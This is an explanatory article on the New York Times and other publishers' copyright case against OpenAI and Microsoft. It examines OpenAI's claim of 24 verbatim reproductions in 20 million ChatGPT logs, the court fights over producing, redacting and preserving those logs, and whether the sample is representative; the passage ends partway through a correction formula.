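# The 24 Verbatim Reproductions in 20 Million ChatGPT Logs: Evidence in the New York Times Copyright Case

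## The lawsuit and the claim about 24 copied passages

Since December 2023, news publishers have been suing OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft for copying their articles without permission. On 4 September 2026, OpenAI asked the federal court in Manhattan to decide the publishers' case in its favour without a trial. Its supporting brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), reports that OpenAI's expert searched for the publishers' articles in a sample of 20 million logged ChatGPT conversations. He found "only 24 instances of verbatim regurgitation", meaning passages that ChatGPT had repeated word for word. OpenAI puts this at "an alleged regurgitation rate of 0.00012%", or about one instance for every 830,000 conversations.

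This is one party's account of its own evidence. OpenAI cites paragraph 219 of its statement of undisputed facts, the numbered list of facts and supporting evidence that its brief relies on. "Undisputed" is OpenAI's label, and the publishers can contest it. OpenAI also says that the publishers' experts ran their own searches and found rates between 0.000002% and 0.00011%. If so, the two sides' counts are of a similar order, and the harder questions are whether these logs were the right place to look and what a low count proves. The word "alleged" also matters, because OpenAI does not concede that any of the 24 passages infringes a copyright, and it notes that a claim about a particular answer would need a separate analysis.

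### The parties and the court

The New York Times Company filed the first of the news cases on 27 December 2023. It accused OpenAI and Microsoft of training their models on its journalism and selling products that could reproduce it. As evidence, it attached Exhibit J, which contains more than 100 pages of examples. According to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, the Times obtained them by giving ChatGPT the first few words or sentences of an article. OpenAI replied that the Times had paid someone to exploit a bug with "deceptive prompts", an accusation the Times called "as irrelevant as it is false".

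Much of the later argument over chat logs goes back to that exchange. Exhibit J was evidence of what ChatGPT could produce for someone who already had the article and typed in its opening, but it did not show how often ordinary users asking ordinary questions received the same thing.

Four more groups of publishers followed the Times:

- the Daily News plaintiffs, publishers of eight newspapers including the New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune and the Denver Post, in April 2024
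- the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), the nonprofit behind *Mother Jones* and *Reveal*, in June 2024
- The Intercept, an online news organisation, also in 2024
- Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, IGN, PCMag and Mashable, in April 2025

Together with the Times, they are called the News Plaintiffs, and the articles they are suing over are called the Asserted Works. OpenAI counts more than 10.8 million of these articles, according to PPC Land, a trade publication covering digital marketing. The Times alone accounts for 6,030,928, published from 1928 to 2024. According to OpenAI, the publishers' own experts say that only 6.3 million of the 10.8 million are in its training data.

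All five cases belong to a multidistrict litigation, a federal procedure that puts related lawsuits before one judge for pretrial work. Judge Sidney H. Stein presides, and Magistrate Judge Ona T. Wang handles discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other evidence. She ordered OpenAI to produce the 20 million logs, and Judge Stein upheld her orders, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. The proceeding also includes suits by book authors, who assert copyright in 212 books and have their own lawyers, experts and briefs.

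The court has narrowed the news cases several times, most recently in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In April 2025, in the Southern District of New York's *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Judge Stein dismissed the publishers' unfair competition claims and some others, but let the main copyright claims go forward. The opinion's descriptions of models that have "memorized" articles and "regurgitate" them are the publishers' allegations, not findings. On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a claim.

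The case covers seven models: GPT-3, the standard and Turbo versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and GPT-4o along with its smaller "mini" version. The list appears in a second brief of the same date and title, OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the authors' cases. OpenAI's later reasoning models and agents are outside the litigation, so the count does not measure what OpenAI sells now.

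### Training, retrieval and output

The publishers object to three different things that OpenAI does with articles, and a search of chat logs bears on them very unequally.

To train a language model, OpenAI collects a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. One source was a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages, and OpenAI acknowledges that some of those pages contained news articles. Software cuts the text into excerpts and converts the words into numbers. The model receives part of an excerpt and predicts the next word. In OpenAI's example from the authors' cases, the excerpt is "drink red wine with", and the model gives "chicken" a 35% chance and "beef" 20%. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next word and slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numerical values that produce its predictions. This happens millions of times.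 The publishers say that copying whole articles for this purpose is itself infringement, even if no user ever sees a sentence from them.

**Retrieval.** A trained model has no information about events after its training data end. In early 2023 OpenAI therefore added Browse, a feature that lets ChatGPT search the web. ChatGPT turns the user's question into a search query and sends it to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which returns links with short snippets. ChatGPT then requests the content of the pages that look useful and uses excerpts to write an answer that links to its sources. The publishers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding, and say it involves making new copies of their articles. OpenAI answers that in over 96% of the instances the publishers complain of, it received only search results from Bing and never requested the article.

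ChatGPT then shows the user its output. If the output contains an article's wording, the user has received a copy of part of that article.

A conversation log contains only what the user typed and what ChatGPT wrote back. A search of the logs can therefore find passages that ChatGPT reproduced, but not the copies OpenAI made earlier to train its models. An article can be in the training data for years without ChatGPT showing a user any of its sentences, so even a count of zero would leave open whether OpenAI copied the article for training.

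If ChatGPT retrieves an article after the user asks a question and paraphrases it in the answer, the answer contains no long match. Where the wording does match, an expert cannot tell from the match alone where the text came from. The model may have produced it from its parameters, copied it from a page it had just retrieved, or repeated an article that the user pasted into the conversation and asked it to reproduce.

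The publishers' own request for judgment, filed the same day, reflects this separation. They want a ruling on training against both companies, but PPC Land reports that they are pressing their claims about grounding and outputs only against Microsoft for now. They say the same claims against OpenAI must wait until the court decides a motion for sanctions, in which the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI uses the 24 instances mainly to defend its training, arguing that a model that almost never repeats an article was plainly not built to replace one.

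### Memorization, regurgitation and paraphrase

The briefs repeatedly use the terms "memorization" and "regurgitation", and the parties do not always distinguish them. A model has memorized a specific passage of its training text when its parameters encode that passage, so that the model can produce it again. Regurgitation is the actual production of the passage, word for word or nearly so, which an observer can see in an answer.

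Microsoft's *Memorandum of Law In Support Of Motion For Summary Judgment* (2026), its brief against the book authors, says the term "memorization" is "something of a misnomer", because people infer memorization from outputs without examining the model. The disagreement over the term reflects a dispute about what the model contains. The publishers argue that a model able to recite an article contains a copy of it, whereas Microsoft says the model contains only billions of mathematical parameters.

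The count of 24 is hard to interpret because a model may never output an article it has memorized. OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for old news articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million additional logs from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation of books and news articles. A low count in ordinary conversations may mean that the models memorized little, but it may equally mean that the safeguards worked or that hardly anyone asked ChatGPT for the text of a newspaper article.

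Suppose a newspaper printed this sentence: "The ferry to Carrow Island stopped running on Tuesday after inspectors found rust in both engines, leaving 340 residents without a way to reach the mainland hospital." A user asks ChatGPT why the ferry is not running. If ChatGPT replies with the same 27 words in the same order, the answer is verbatim. If it replies that corroded engines have put the Carrow Island ferry out of service and cut some 340 people off from their hospital, the answer is a paraphrase. The user learns the same facts either way. A program that looks for long runs of identical words will find the verbatim answer if 27 words meets its threshold, but it will miss the paraphrase.

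Copyright law makes a similar distinction between the wording of a report, which it protects, and the facts, which anyone can use. In his 2025 opinion, Judge Stein dismissed CIR's claim over ChatGPT's abridgements of its articles because the abridgements in its complaint were not substantially similar to the originals. But a word-matching program does not separate wording from facts exactly as the law does. The Times also complains of answers that closely summarise its articles, and a count of verbatim passages omits these.

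### What OpenAI is asking the judge to do

OpenAI's main defence is fair use, the rule in US law that permits some copying without the owner's consent. A court weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of the work was copied, and the effect on the work's market. OpenAI cites the rarity of regurgitation on the first and last factors, arguing that training served a new purpose and that ChatGPT does not substitute for a newspaper.

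The motion is for summary judgment, which allows a judge to decide a claim without a trial when the parties have no genuine dispute about any fact that could change the outcome. Fair use mixes fact and law. Once the facts are settled, the judge can weigh the fair use factors and decide the question himself, so each side wants to present its numbers as indisputable. If the publishers show a genuine dispute about the count of 24 and persuade Judge Stein that the count matters to the result, he has a reason to hold a trial. If they accept the count, he can still disagree with OpenAI about its significance.

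The publishers opposed the motion in October 2026, asking Judge Stein not to hold that training on news is fair use, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*. The US Justice Department has filed a brief supporting OpenAI. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were still waiting for a decision in early November. A trial could take place in 2027, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up*, published the week after the filings.

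### The other figure of 24

Microsoft also filed in the same proceeding on 4 September 2026 and, coincidentally, reported 24 instances of copied text too. Its figure comes from the authors' cases and concerns books and Microsoft's own chatbot, Copilot, rather than news articles and ChatGPT. The authors' expert, Shawn Shan, reviewed 8.2 million Copilot conversations and found 24 responses that shared 30 words with one of the authors' books. Microsoft gives the rate as 0.00029%.

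Press coverage makes the two easy to confuse. PPC Land opened its report with OpenAI's 24 reproductions in 20 million logs. The Next Web's *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* opened with Microsoft's 24 in 8.2 million. Both openings are accurate, but someone who has read one and half remembers the other could well believe that ChatGPT copied 24 passages in 8.2 million conversations, or that two independent searches for news articles agreed.

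Microsoft says it gave the news publishers' expert 8.2 million Copilot logs chosen because they contained keywords connected with the News Plaintiffs' websites, according to The Verge's *Microsoft says virtually nobody was grabbing NYT articles through its chatbot*. OpenAI's 20 million logs are a sample of consumer conversations with ChatGPT. Because the two sets contain different kinds of logs, the percentages found by dividing 24 by each total are not comparable.

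OpenAI's filings give two other figures. In the authors' cases, it says that at most 0.00007% of ChatGPT logs repeated text from their books. In the news brief, in a separate argument about copyright notices, it refers to 68 alleged regurgitations across 108 million conversations. That total equals the 20 million logs plus the 88 million that Magistrate Judge Wang ordered in March, and the 68 are all the instances that both sides' experts identified in their opening reports.

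## How the publishers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations

The publishers first asked for chat logs in May 2024 but did not have the sample of 20 million conversations in usable form until 22 January 2026. For most of that time, the parties disagreed about how much of its data OpenAI could search and whether the private chats of people outside the lawsuit should go to the publishers' lawyers.

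The publishers first made a fairly narrow request for logs "related to" their content, with each user's query beside ChatGPT's answer, according to OpenAI's (2025) *Updated Memorandum of Law in Support of OpenAI's Rule 72(a) Objections*. The book authors asked for something similar in June 2024. OpenAI answered that it could not readily find such logs because it compresses conversations before moving them to long-term offline storage, which leaves only some metadata, such as the date, visible. It said it would have to decompress and process billions of chats to find every one that mentions The New York Times. The parties therefore agreed to decompress a sample and draw statistical conclusions from it. The publishers have since accused OpenAI of misleading them about what it could search.

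### The preservation order

While the lawyers negotiated, OpenAI kept deleting some conversations, including those that users had chosen to delete. In January 2025 the publishers asked the court to stop this. OpenAI replied that it had no existing technology for saving only the chats that referred to the publishers' articles. Magistrate Judge Wang at first refused to order OpenAI to preserve all chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation*, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the ones users wanted deleted.

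On 13 May 2025, she wrote in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025) that even OpenAI's latest responses left unclear whether it had taken, or would take, any steps to set this material aside. She ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate, from that day on, all output log data that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or had a statutory right to it, as the lawyers Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025) explain in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*. Three days later she declined to reconsider, saying it was too early to weigh the burden on OpenAI or to judge whether deletions would bias a sample.

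That possible bias was the main argument for the order. If people who used ChatGPT to get newspaper articles were more likely than others to delete their chats, the surviving logs would understate the copying. OpenAI argued to Judge Stein in Entry 598 of *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that no evidence in the record justified such a sweeping order, but he upheld it on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he called it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete data because they might be using the model to infringe copyrights. Such an inference is enough to justify keeping evidence, but it doesn't establish how many such users there were.

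Judge Wang had told the parties in May that the preservation order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025). In October the two sides agreed to end it, in a *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI's duty to save new data ended as of 26 September 2025, except for certain accounts that the parties listed by web domain. OpenAI had to keep the data it had already segregated, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The publishers say OpenAI never complied with the order, which is one ground for their sanctions motion.

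### From 1.4 billion conversations to 20 million

A week after the preservation order, the publishers proposed a sampling method that, by OpenAI's count, would have included more than 1.4 billion conversations. On its website, OpenAI describes this as a demand that it turn over 1.4 billion private chats. In its court filing, however, OpenAI gives 1.4 billion as the size of a proposed sample and maintains that the parties did not discuss until October which of the sampled conversations the publishers would receive.

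OpenAI offered up to 20 million conversations in June 2025. The publishers asked the court for 120 million, covering December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI objected that every additional record would add engineering and computing work. Its employee Vincent Monaco estimated in a sworn declaration that removing identifying details from even 20 million conversations would take three to four weeks.

In arguing for the larger sample, the publishers and their expert had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations would be relevant to their claims. A sample of 20 million would then contain 200 to 1,200 relevant conversations, and a sample of 120 million would contain six times as many. Because such conversations are so rare, the size of the sample affects how much anyone can learn about them. OpenAI's later figure of 24 is much lower than the estimate, but it counts verbatim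 passages, while the estimate, as OpenAI describes it, covers conversations with some specific relevance to the publishers' works or claims.

In August, the publishers agreed to accept 20 million conversations. They say they accepted this number only as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more. They chose nearly 20 million conversations from metadata that OpenAI had given them, and OpenAI began to retrieve, decompress and de-identify the conversations.

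### OpenAI's plan to hand over only the hits

The parties had agreed on the number of conversations but not on which of them the publishers would see. On 14 October 2025 the publishers asked OpenAI to commit to producing the entire sample. OpenAI refused and offered to help pick out the relevant conversations. The next day the publishers asked the court to compel production, accusing OpenAI of breaking an agreement that OpenAI says never existed. They wanted the whole sample in a readily searchable format, on a hard drive or in a private cloud, according to a passage quoted by the technology blog Techdirt in *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*.

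At the end of October, OpenAI proposed an alternative. It would search the conversations for the publishers' articles using agreed search terms and n-gram matching, which checks whether runs of consecutive words in one text also appear in another. It would hand over the matching conversations under confidentiality rules. For the rest, the publishers would receive only the results of classifiers, programs that sort conversations into categories such as news-related use. Their lawyers could then learn how people used ChatGPT in those conversations without reading them.

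OpenAI presents this as an obviously less intrusive way to get the same evidence. It points out that both sides had already used n-gram matching on the training data, and that the plaintiffs had already asked for and received classifier data. It says the publishers' only answer was a vague reference to work product, the legal protection for material that lawyers prepare for a case.

The plan would have protected users better but limited what the publishers could check. If OpenAI had run the searches and delivered the hits, the publishers could have examined every match but not searched the remaining conversations for paraphrases or passages slightly too short to count. Whether a figure such as 24 is too low depends largely on what the search missed.

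### Why the court ordered all 20 million

Judge Wang sided with the publishers in an order dated 7 November 2025, which reached the parties on 10 November. She ordered OpenAI to produce the logs "in whole" by 14 November or within seven days of completing de-identification, whichever was later. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025), she found that OpenAI had failed to explain why its users' privacy was at risk, given that a protective order already limited what the parties could do with evidence. She also cited *Concord Music Group v. Anthropic*, a California case in which Anthropic had to produce a sample of five million records. OpenAI replied that Anthropic had volunteered its whole sample, so the California court never had to decide whether privacy concerns should prevent such a disclosure.

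OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider and also made its case to the public. In a letter to her, partly reproduced on the programmer Willison's blog (2025), it argued that no court would let people suing Google read the emails of tens of millions of Gmail users. In its letter of 14 November, OpenAI (2025) accused the publishers of a double standard. The Times had resisted producing 82,150 of its own chat logs, arguing that this would be disproportionate and too burdensome and that reporters' privilege covered them. Judge Wang had refused to order the Times to produce those logs.

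OpenAI also argued that by estimating that at most 0.006% of the conversations were relevant, the publishers had conceded that more than 99.99% were not. In its first appeal to Judge Stein, the *Memorandum of Law in Support of OpenAI Defendants' Objection* (2025), OpenAI added that the publishers had formally requested only logs related to their content. On that reading, the court had given them far more than they had requested.

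Judge Wang gave fuller reasons on 3 December, when she declined to change her decision. She held that all 20 million conversations were relevant. Those that reproduced articles were relevant to the publishers' claims about ChatGPT's output, and the rest were relevant to OpenAI's defence, which relies on the argument that people mostly use ChatGPT for things unrelated to the plaintiffs' works. OpenAI accepted that the rest had this general relevance, but it thought classifiers could supply the evidence. Its use of the sample since then supports the judge's view. The rate of 0.00012% in its September 2026 brief depends on the millions of conversations in which its expert found no reproductions, and the publishers could not have checked whether he had missed any without the full sample.

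Proportionality requires a court to weigh the value of evidence against the burden of producing it. The judge found the burden on OpenAI and its users minimal. OpenAI was already de-identifying the entire sample, and in a footnote she wondered why it would spend the money if it had never meant to produce all of it. She suggested that the possible explanations did not reflect well on the company. OpenAI answered that it always de-identifies conversations before analysing their content, and had done so with a million messages for its own research on how people use ChatGPT.

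She called users' privacy concerns "sincere" but thought three safeguards were enough. The National Law Review summarises them as the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the de-identification and the protective order. OpenAI disputed all three. It argued that a smaller sample did not help the people whose chats were in it, and that a protective order controls information only after the other side has received it.

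OpenAI's strongest objection was to relying on de-identification. The process removes names, contact details and identifying numbers, but two OpenAI witnesses swore that it was not designed to remove private facts that don't identify someone on their own, such as medical details or a company's source code. Such facts can still be used to identify a person. In 2006 AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them. OpenAI says nobody rebutted its witnesses, and Techdirt criticised the ruling on similar grounds.

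On 4 December Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the same logs to the book authors and refused to suspend production while OpenAI appealed. According to MLex's *OpenAI must turn over 20m ChatGPT conversations, US magistrate judge reiterates* (2025), she wrote that filing an objection does not excuse a party from obeying an order while the objection is pending.

### Judge Stein's affirmance

A district judge can overturn this kind of order only if the magistrate judge made a clear error or misapplied the law. On 5 January 2026, Judge Stein found that Judge Wang had done neither and had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

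OpenAI had relied heavily on *SEC v. Rajaratnam*, a 2010 decision by the federal appeals court for New York. The trial judge in that case had ordered defendants to give the Securities and Exchange Commission thousands of wiretapped conversations, many of them involving innocent people. The appeals court held that he should have limited the disclosure to relevant conversations. Judge Stein thought the comparison weak because the legality of those wiretaps was in dispute, whereas ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business.

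OpenAI had offered to run the searches itself, but he observed that the company had cited no case requiring a court to order "the least burdensome discovery possible". He decided only that Judge Wang was free to choose a different plan, not that OpenAI's would have failed to produce the evidence.

### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI had by then already given the publishers one version of the sample, on 15 December 2025. The publishers say an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions in it. OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust".

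At a hearing on 15 January, Judge Wang called the volume of redactions "frankly mindboggling" and told OpenAI to redo the work quickly and redact less, as Whitford and Rubenfeld (2026) report in *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says*. She calculated more than a thousand redactions per log, based on 15.4 million logs. Spread over the full 20 million, the average would be about 950. OpenAI explained that it had "augmented" its usual redaction tool. The judge replied that the added layers had made the data unusable, and that the explanation was no excuse after months of fighting over the logs.

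The News Plaintiffs treat the episode as part of a long campaign of obstruction. More innocently, OpenAI may have used heavier redaction to remove sensitive facts that, as it had argued for weeks, its ordinary process would leave in the chats. But OpenAI had also proposed searching the logs for the publishers' articles, and the first version was probably too heavily redacted for anyone to do that properly.

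It delivered a less redacted set on 22 January. The News Plaintiffs say this left them one week before the end of fact discovery. But in the same brief they describe 15 December as two months before that deadline and 8 April as six weeks after it, which would put it in the second half of February, roughly four or five weeks after the second delivery. The publishers also complain that the new version still hid some of their names and web domains, which made it harder to search.

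OpenAI gave the publishers restricted access to the conversations rather than a copy to keep. It says that its access controls prevent them from copying or printing anything that is not directly relevant to the case, and Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that they would be able to search the data under those limits. The publishers say that their lawyers and experts reviewed output logs and training data in what the parties call the "sandbox". OpenAI first proposed this arrangement for the training data, using laptops in a single room in San Francisco. The restrictions protect users but also prevent independent researchers from rerunning the search that produced the 24 instances.

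### Project Giraffe and the 88 million earlier conversations

Five days after the second delivery, the publishers' lawyers questioned Monaco under oath about Project Giraffe, OpenAI's effort to stop its models from regurgitating text. The News Plaintiffs trace this work to May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. The project led to a filter that blocks copied passages, and its staff gathered large sets of real ChatGPT conversations for their evaluations. By June 2023, one set contained 78 million conversations with identifying details already removed, and another set contained 10 million.

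The publishers first saw the word "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. In June 2025 they requested a dataset that they later learned included the 78 million conversations, and then asked the court to compel OpenAI to produce it. OpenAI told the court that it had not refused to produce anything and that the publishers had mischaracterised the datasets. Judge Wang told the parties to keep talking.

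Monaco was testifying on OpenAI's behalf, so the company had a duty to prepare him and his answers would bind it. Judge Wang's *Opinion & Order re Monaco Deposition* (2026) notes that Monaco had prepared for between two and five hours and had spoken only to lawyers. He said "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's counsel objected more than 200 times. According to the publishers, he could not determine whether the filter covered Times articles. This makes it harder to tell how far the filter explains the low count of 24.

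Three days after his testimony, the publishers asked the court for the 78 million conversations and for OpenAI's Giraffe evaluations. On 11 February, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to answer questions about Project Giraffe, as Moreno (2026) reported in *Judge Seeks Clarity On OpenAI's 'Project Giraffe' For IP Suit*.

OpenAI objected that the earlier conversations were "non-representative, incomplete" and useless to the case, and that producing them so close to the end of fact discovery would be a massive burden. It also said the sample of 20 million already represented the data they came from.

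The 78 million conversations are a poor basis for an overall rate. OpenAI's staff collected them for their own purposes, and since the set was complete by June 2023, it covers at most about the first seven months of ChatGPT and contains nothing from later models such as GPT-4o. But the publishers had a good reason to want early conversations. Bloomberg Law reported that both sets predate the filter, so they can show how often the models repeated articles without it. A sample spread over two years mixes conversations from before and after the filter was introduced.

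On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce both "reservoirs" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). The parties were to work out how to protect users in light of her earlier rulings on de-identification. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that they would discuss the details at a confidential settlement conference that Friday.

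In her 7 April opinion on the deposition, she found Monaco insufficiently prepared and postponed any decision on penalties until the publishers had questioned him for another three and a half hours.

That second session took place the next day. The public account of it comes from the News Plaintiffs' sanctions brief, which is heavily redacted. The plaintiffs say Monaco admitted that OpenAI could search output logs and had compiled both de-identified sets. Yet in May 2025 he had sworn that OpenAI's infrastructure had no mechanism for searching a large set of decompressed logs for specific content, and that building one would be costly. According to the publishers, OpenAI persuaded them and the court to accept a small sample by exaggerating the difficulty of a large one.

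The two statements conflict more on some points than on others. The Giraffe staff worked with conversations they had already extracted, so their tools are not evidence that OpenAI could have searched the tens of billions of compressed logs in offline storage. OpenAI had also told the court in February that the Giraffe evaluations addressed a different question from the publishers', though its lawyer conceded that the two were closely related. But Monaco's 2025 declaration also covered large sets of logs that OpenAI had already decompressed. If the company had by then searched tens of millions of such conversations for copied text, that part of the declaration is hard to defend.

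In May 2026 OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been available to them since April 2025, on the machine it had set up for inspecting training data. The publishers replied that this made no sense, because OpenAI had spent months opposing production of the same conversations on privacy grounds. If OpenAI is right, the publishers had access to the larger set, without knowing it, four months before they agreed to accept 20 million conversations instead.

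## How the sample was drawn and whether it is representative

The 20 million conversations come from the consumer versions of ChatGPT (Free, Plus and Pro). OpenAI told the court in May 2025 that it had kept tens of billions of user conversations, so the sample is well under 1% of the archive. A rate calculated from such a small sample is useful only if the sample resembles the rest of the archive.

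OpenAI's *Fighting the New York Times’ invasion of user privacy* (2025), a statement to its users, describes the 20 million conversations as "randomly sampled from Dec. 2022 to Nov. 2024", roughly the first two years of ChatGPT. The News Plaintiffs' sanctions motion of 9 July 2026 gives the same dates, but for the 120 million conversations they originally wanted. OpenAI's statement is therefore the direct evidence for the smaller sample's dates, and the motion is consistent with it.

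Whether the sample was drawn randomly is harder to confirm. The publishers picked the conversations using metadata from OpenAI. They say they picked carefully, to represent all of ChatGPT's outputs "as much as possible". They may have given every conversation in the metadata an equal chance of selection, or they may have used stratified sampling, taking set numbers from each month or each model.

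Both methods can be random, but dividing 24 by 20 million estimates the rate for the whole archive only if every conversation had the same chance of selection. If the publishers took extra conversations from ChatGPT's early months, for instance, an expert would have to give those conversations less weight when calculating the overall rate.

The publishers selected the sample themselves, so they object only to what OpenAI deleted before the selection and what it replaced afterwards.

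### What the sample leaves out

According to OpenAI's statement, the sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business accounts, as well as the API, which developers use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The count of 24 therefore leaves out any verbatim reproductions produced when, for example, a company uses an Enterprise account to summarize news articles or a website uses the API to rewrite them.

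This omission could matter because some developers have built products for reading news. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* reports that the publishers list third-party tools such as Bypass Paywall and NYTimesGPT. Some of these are custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Consumers use them inside ChatGPT, so the sample could include some of those conversations, but it could not include conversations with software built on the API.

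The publishers can't easily fill the gap. They say OpenAI destroyed virtually all its API logs and told them it does not control the Enterprise logs. They also say that shortly after the Times sued, OpenAI searched its API logs for the examples in Exhibit J, the Times's own demonstrations of copying. *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs* (Belanger, 2026) describes an earlier filing in which the publishers accused OpenAI of preserving evidence of the publishers' own tests while deleting evidence of other people obtaining articles.

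The consumer logs are incomplete too. OpenAI keeps recent logs in searchable "30-day tables" before it compresses them for storage or deletes them. It normally deletes chats that users ask it to remove and those from Temporary Chat, a mode for conversations that users do not want saved. The publishers could choose only from conversations that OpenAI still had, so if someone persuaded ChatGPT to print an article in 2023 and deleted the chat that year, the chat could not be selected.

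### Why a larger sample would not help

Any random sample may contain a slightly higher or lower share of copied articles than the full archive. This chance error shrinks as the sample grows, which is one reason the publishers wanted 120 million conversations. But a larger sample would still leave out conversations whose logs no longer exist.

Suppose people had a billion conversations with ChatGPT and 2,000 of them reproduced a newspaper article, a rate of 0.0002%. Users then delete 100 million conversations, including 1,500 of the reproductions. The remaining 900 million contain 500 reproductions, a rate of about 0.00006%. A random sample of 20 million would contain about 11 of them, and a sample of 120 million about 67. Either sample would give an estimate less than a third of the true rate, because a larger sample narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct for the deletions.

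The error could also go the other way. If people mostly delete chats about their health or their relationships, newspaper articles could be more common in the surviving logs than they were in all conversations. Knowing which way the sample is skewed requires comparing deleted conversations with retained ones.

### Compression and the preservation order

The sanctions motion combines several complaints about the logs, not all of which affect whether the sample is representative. OpenAI opposed the motion in mid-August, saying it had spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" producing evidence (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’*, 2026). It also accused the publishers of mischaracterising events and basing their request on routine discovery practices (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).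 OpenAI answered some of the individual complaints more directly in earlier filings.

The publishers complain that OpenAI compressed tens of billions of consumer logs after the Times sued. OpenAI replies that it compresses logs because of their volume. Compression does not destroy conversations, and OpenAI decompressed about 20 million of them to make the sample, so this complaint is mainly about cost and delay. The publishers argue that OpenAI could have searched each month's logs for their articles while the text was still in the 30-day tables. If it had, the parties might now have a count from nearly all consumer conversations instead of an estimate from a sample.

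Deletion is a more serious problem. The publishers say that while Judge Wang's preservation order was in force, OpenAI deleted over a million of the conversations they had selected, about 5% of the sample, and replaced them with others. They say Vincent Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard and took no steps to comply.

That account is difficult to reconcile with other documents in the case, which indicate that OpenAI had preserved some data. In May 2025 OpenAI told Judge Wang that it was taking what steps it could to comply. The following month, OpenAI's *Proposed Order re Conversation Data Sampling* (2025) referred to a table of consumer logs already segregated and preserved because of her order. The October stipulation, which the publishers signed and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered as an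 order, also dealt with data that OpenAI had already segregated.

OpenAI may have preserved new chats but kept deleting older ones from its archive when users asked. This would explain how conversations from 2022 to 2024 could disappear in 2025, but would not excuse the loss, because the order covered them too. Some of the losses may also predate the order, since OpenAI supplied its list of metadata months before the publishers made their selection in August. At a hearing in February 2026, Judge Wang said there was "an ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied.

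### The conversations that OpenAI replaced

On 22 January 2026, the day OpenAI delivered the less redacted logs, its lawyers told the publishers by email about a further 731,402 substitutions, which they blamed on a "processing error". Monaco explained the error when he testified the following week, but his explanation is redacted in the public version of the motion.

The publishers count these substitutions as another 5% and say that OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the sample, inserting more than two million conversations of its own choosing. Their figures are slightly too high, because the 731,402 substituted conversations are 3.7% of the 20 million. Adding the deleted 5% gives 8.7%, or about 1.7 million conversations.

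Replacing lost conversations with random ones keeps the sample the same size but may make it less representative. If a user deleted a chat because it contained a paywalled article, the substitute will probably be about something else. Technical errors could also remove some kinds of conversation more often than others. For example, a program that fails on very long records would tend to lose conversations that reproduce much of an article, since those are likely to be long. If the error was unrelated to what the conversations contained, random substitutes would do little harm.

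The publishers' 10% figure can be used to estimate how much the substitutions could matter. It would mean that OpenAI replaced 2 million conversations in the sample. If those conversations had reproduced articles at ten times the ordinary rate, and their substitutes did so at the ordinary rate of 0.00012%, the other 18 million would contain 21.6 instances and the 2 million originals would have contained 24 instead of 2.4. The total would be about 46 in 20 million, which would raise the rate for the full sample from 0.00012% to about 0.00023%.

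The same calculation works for other assumptions. If *r* is the observed rate, *m* the missing share of conversations and *k* the number of times more often the missing ones reproduced articles, then:

corrected rate = *r* × (1 + *m* × (*k* − 1))

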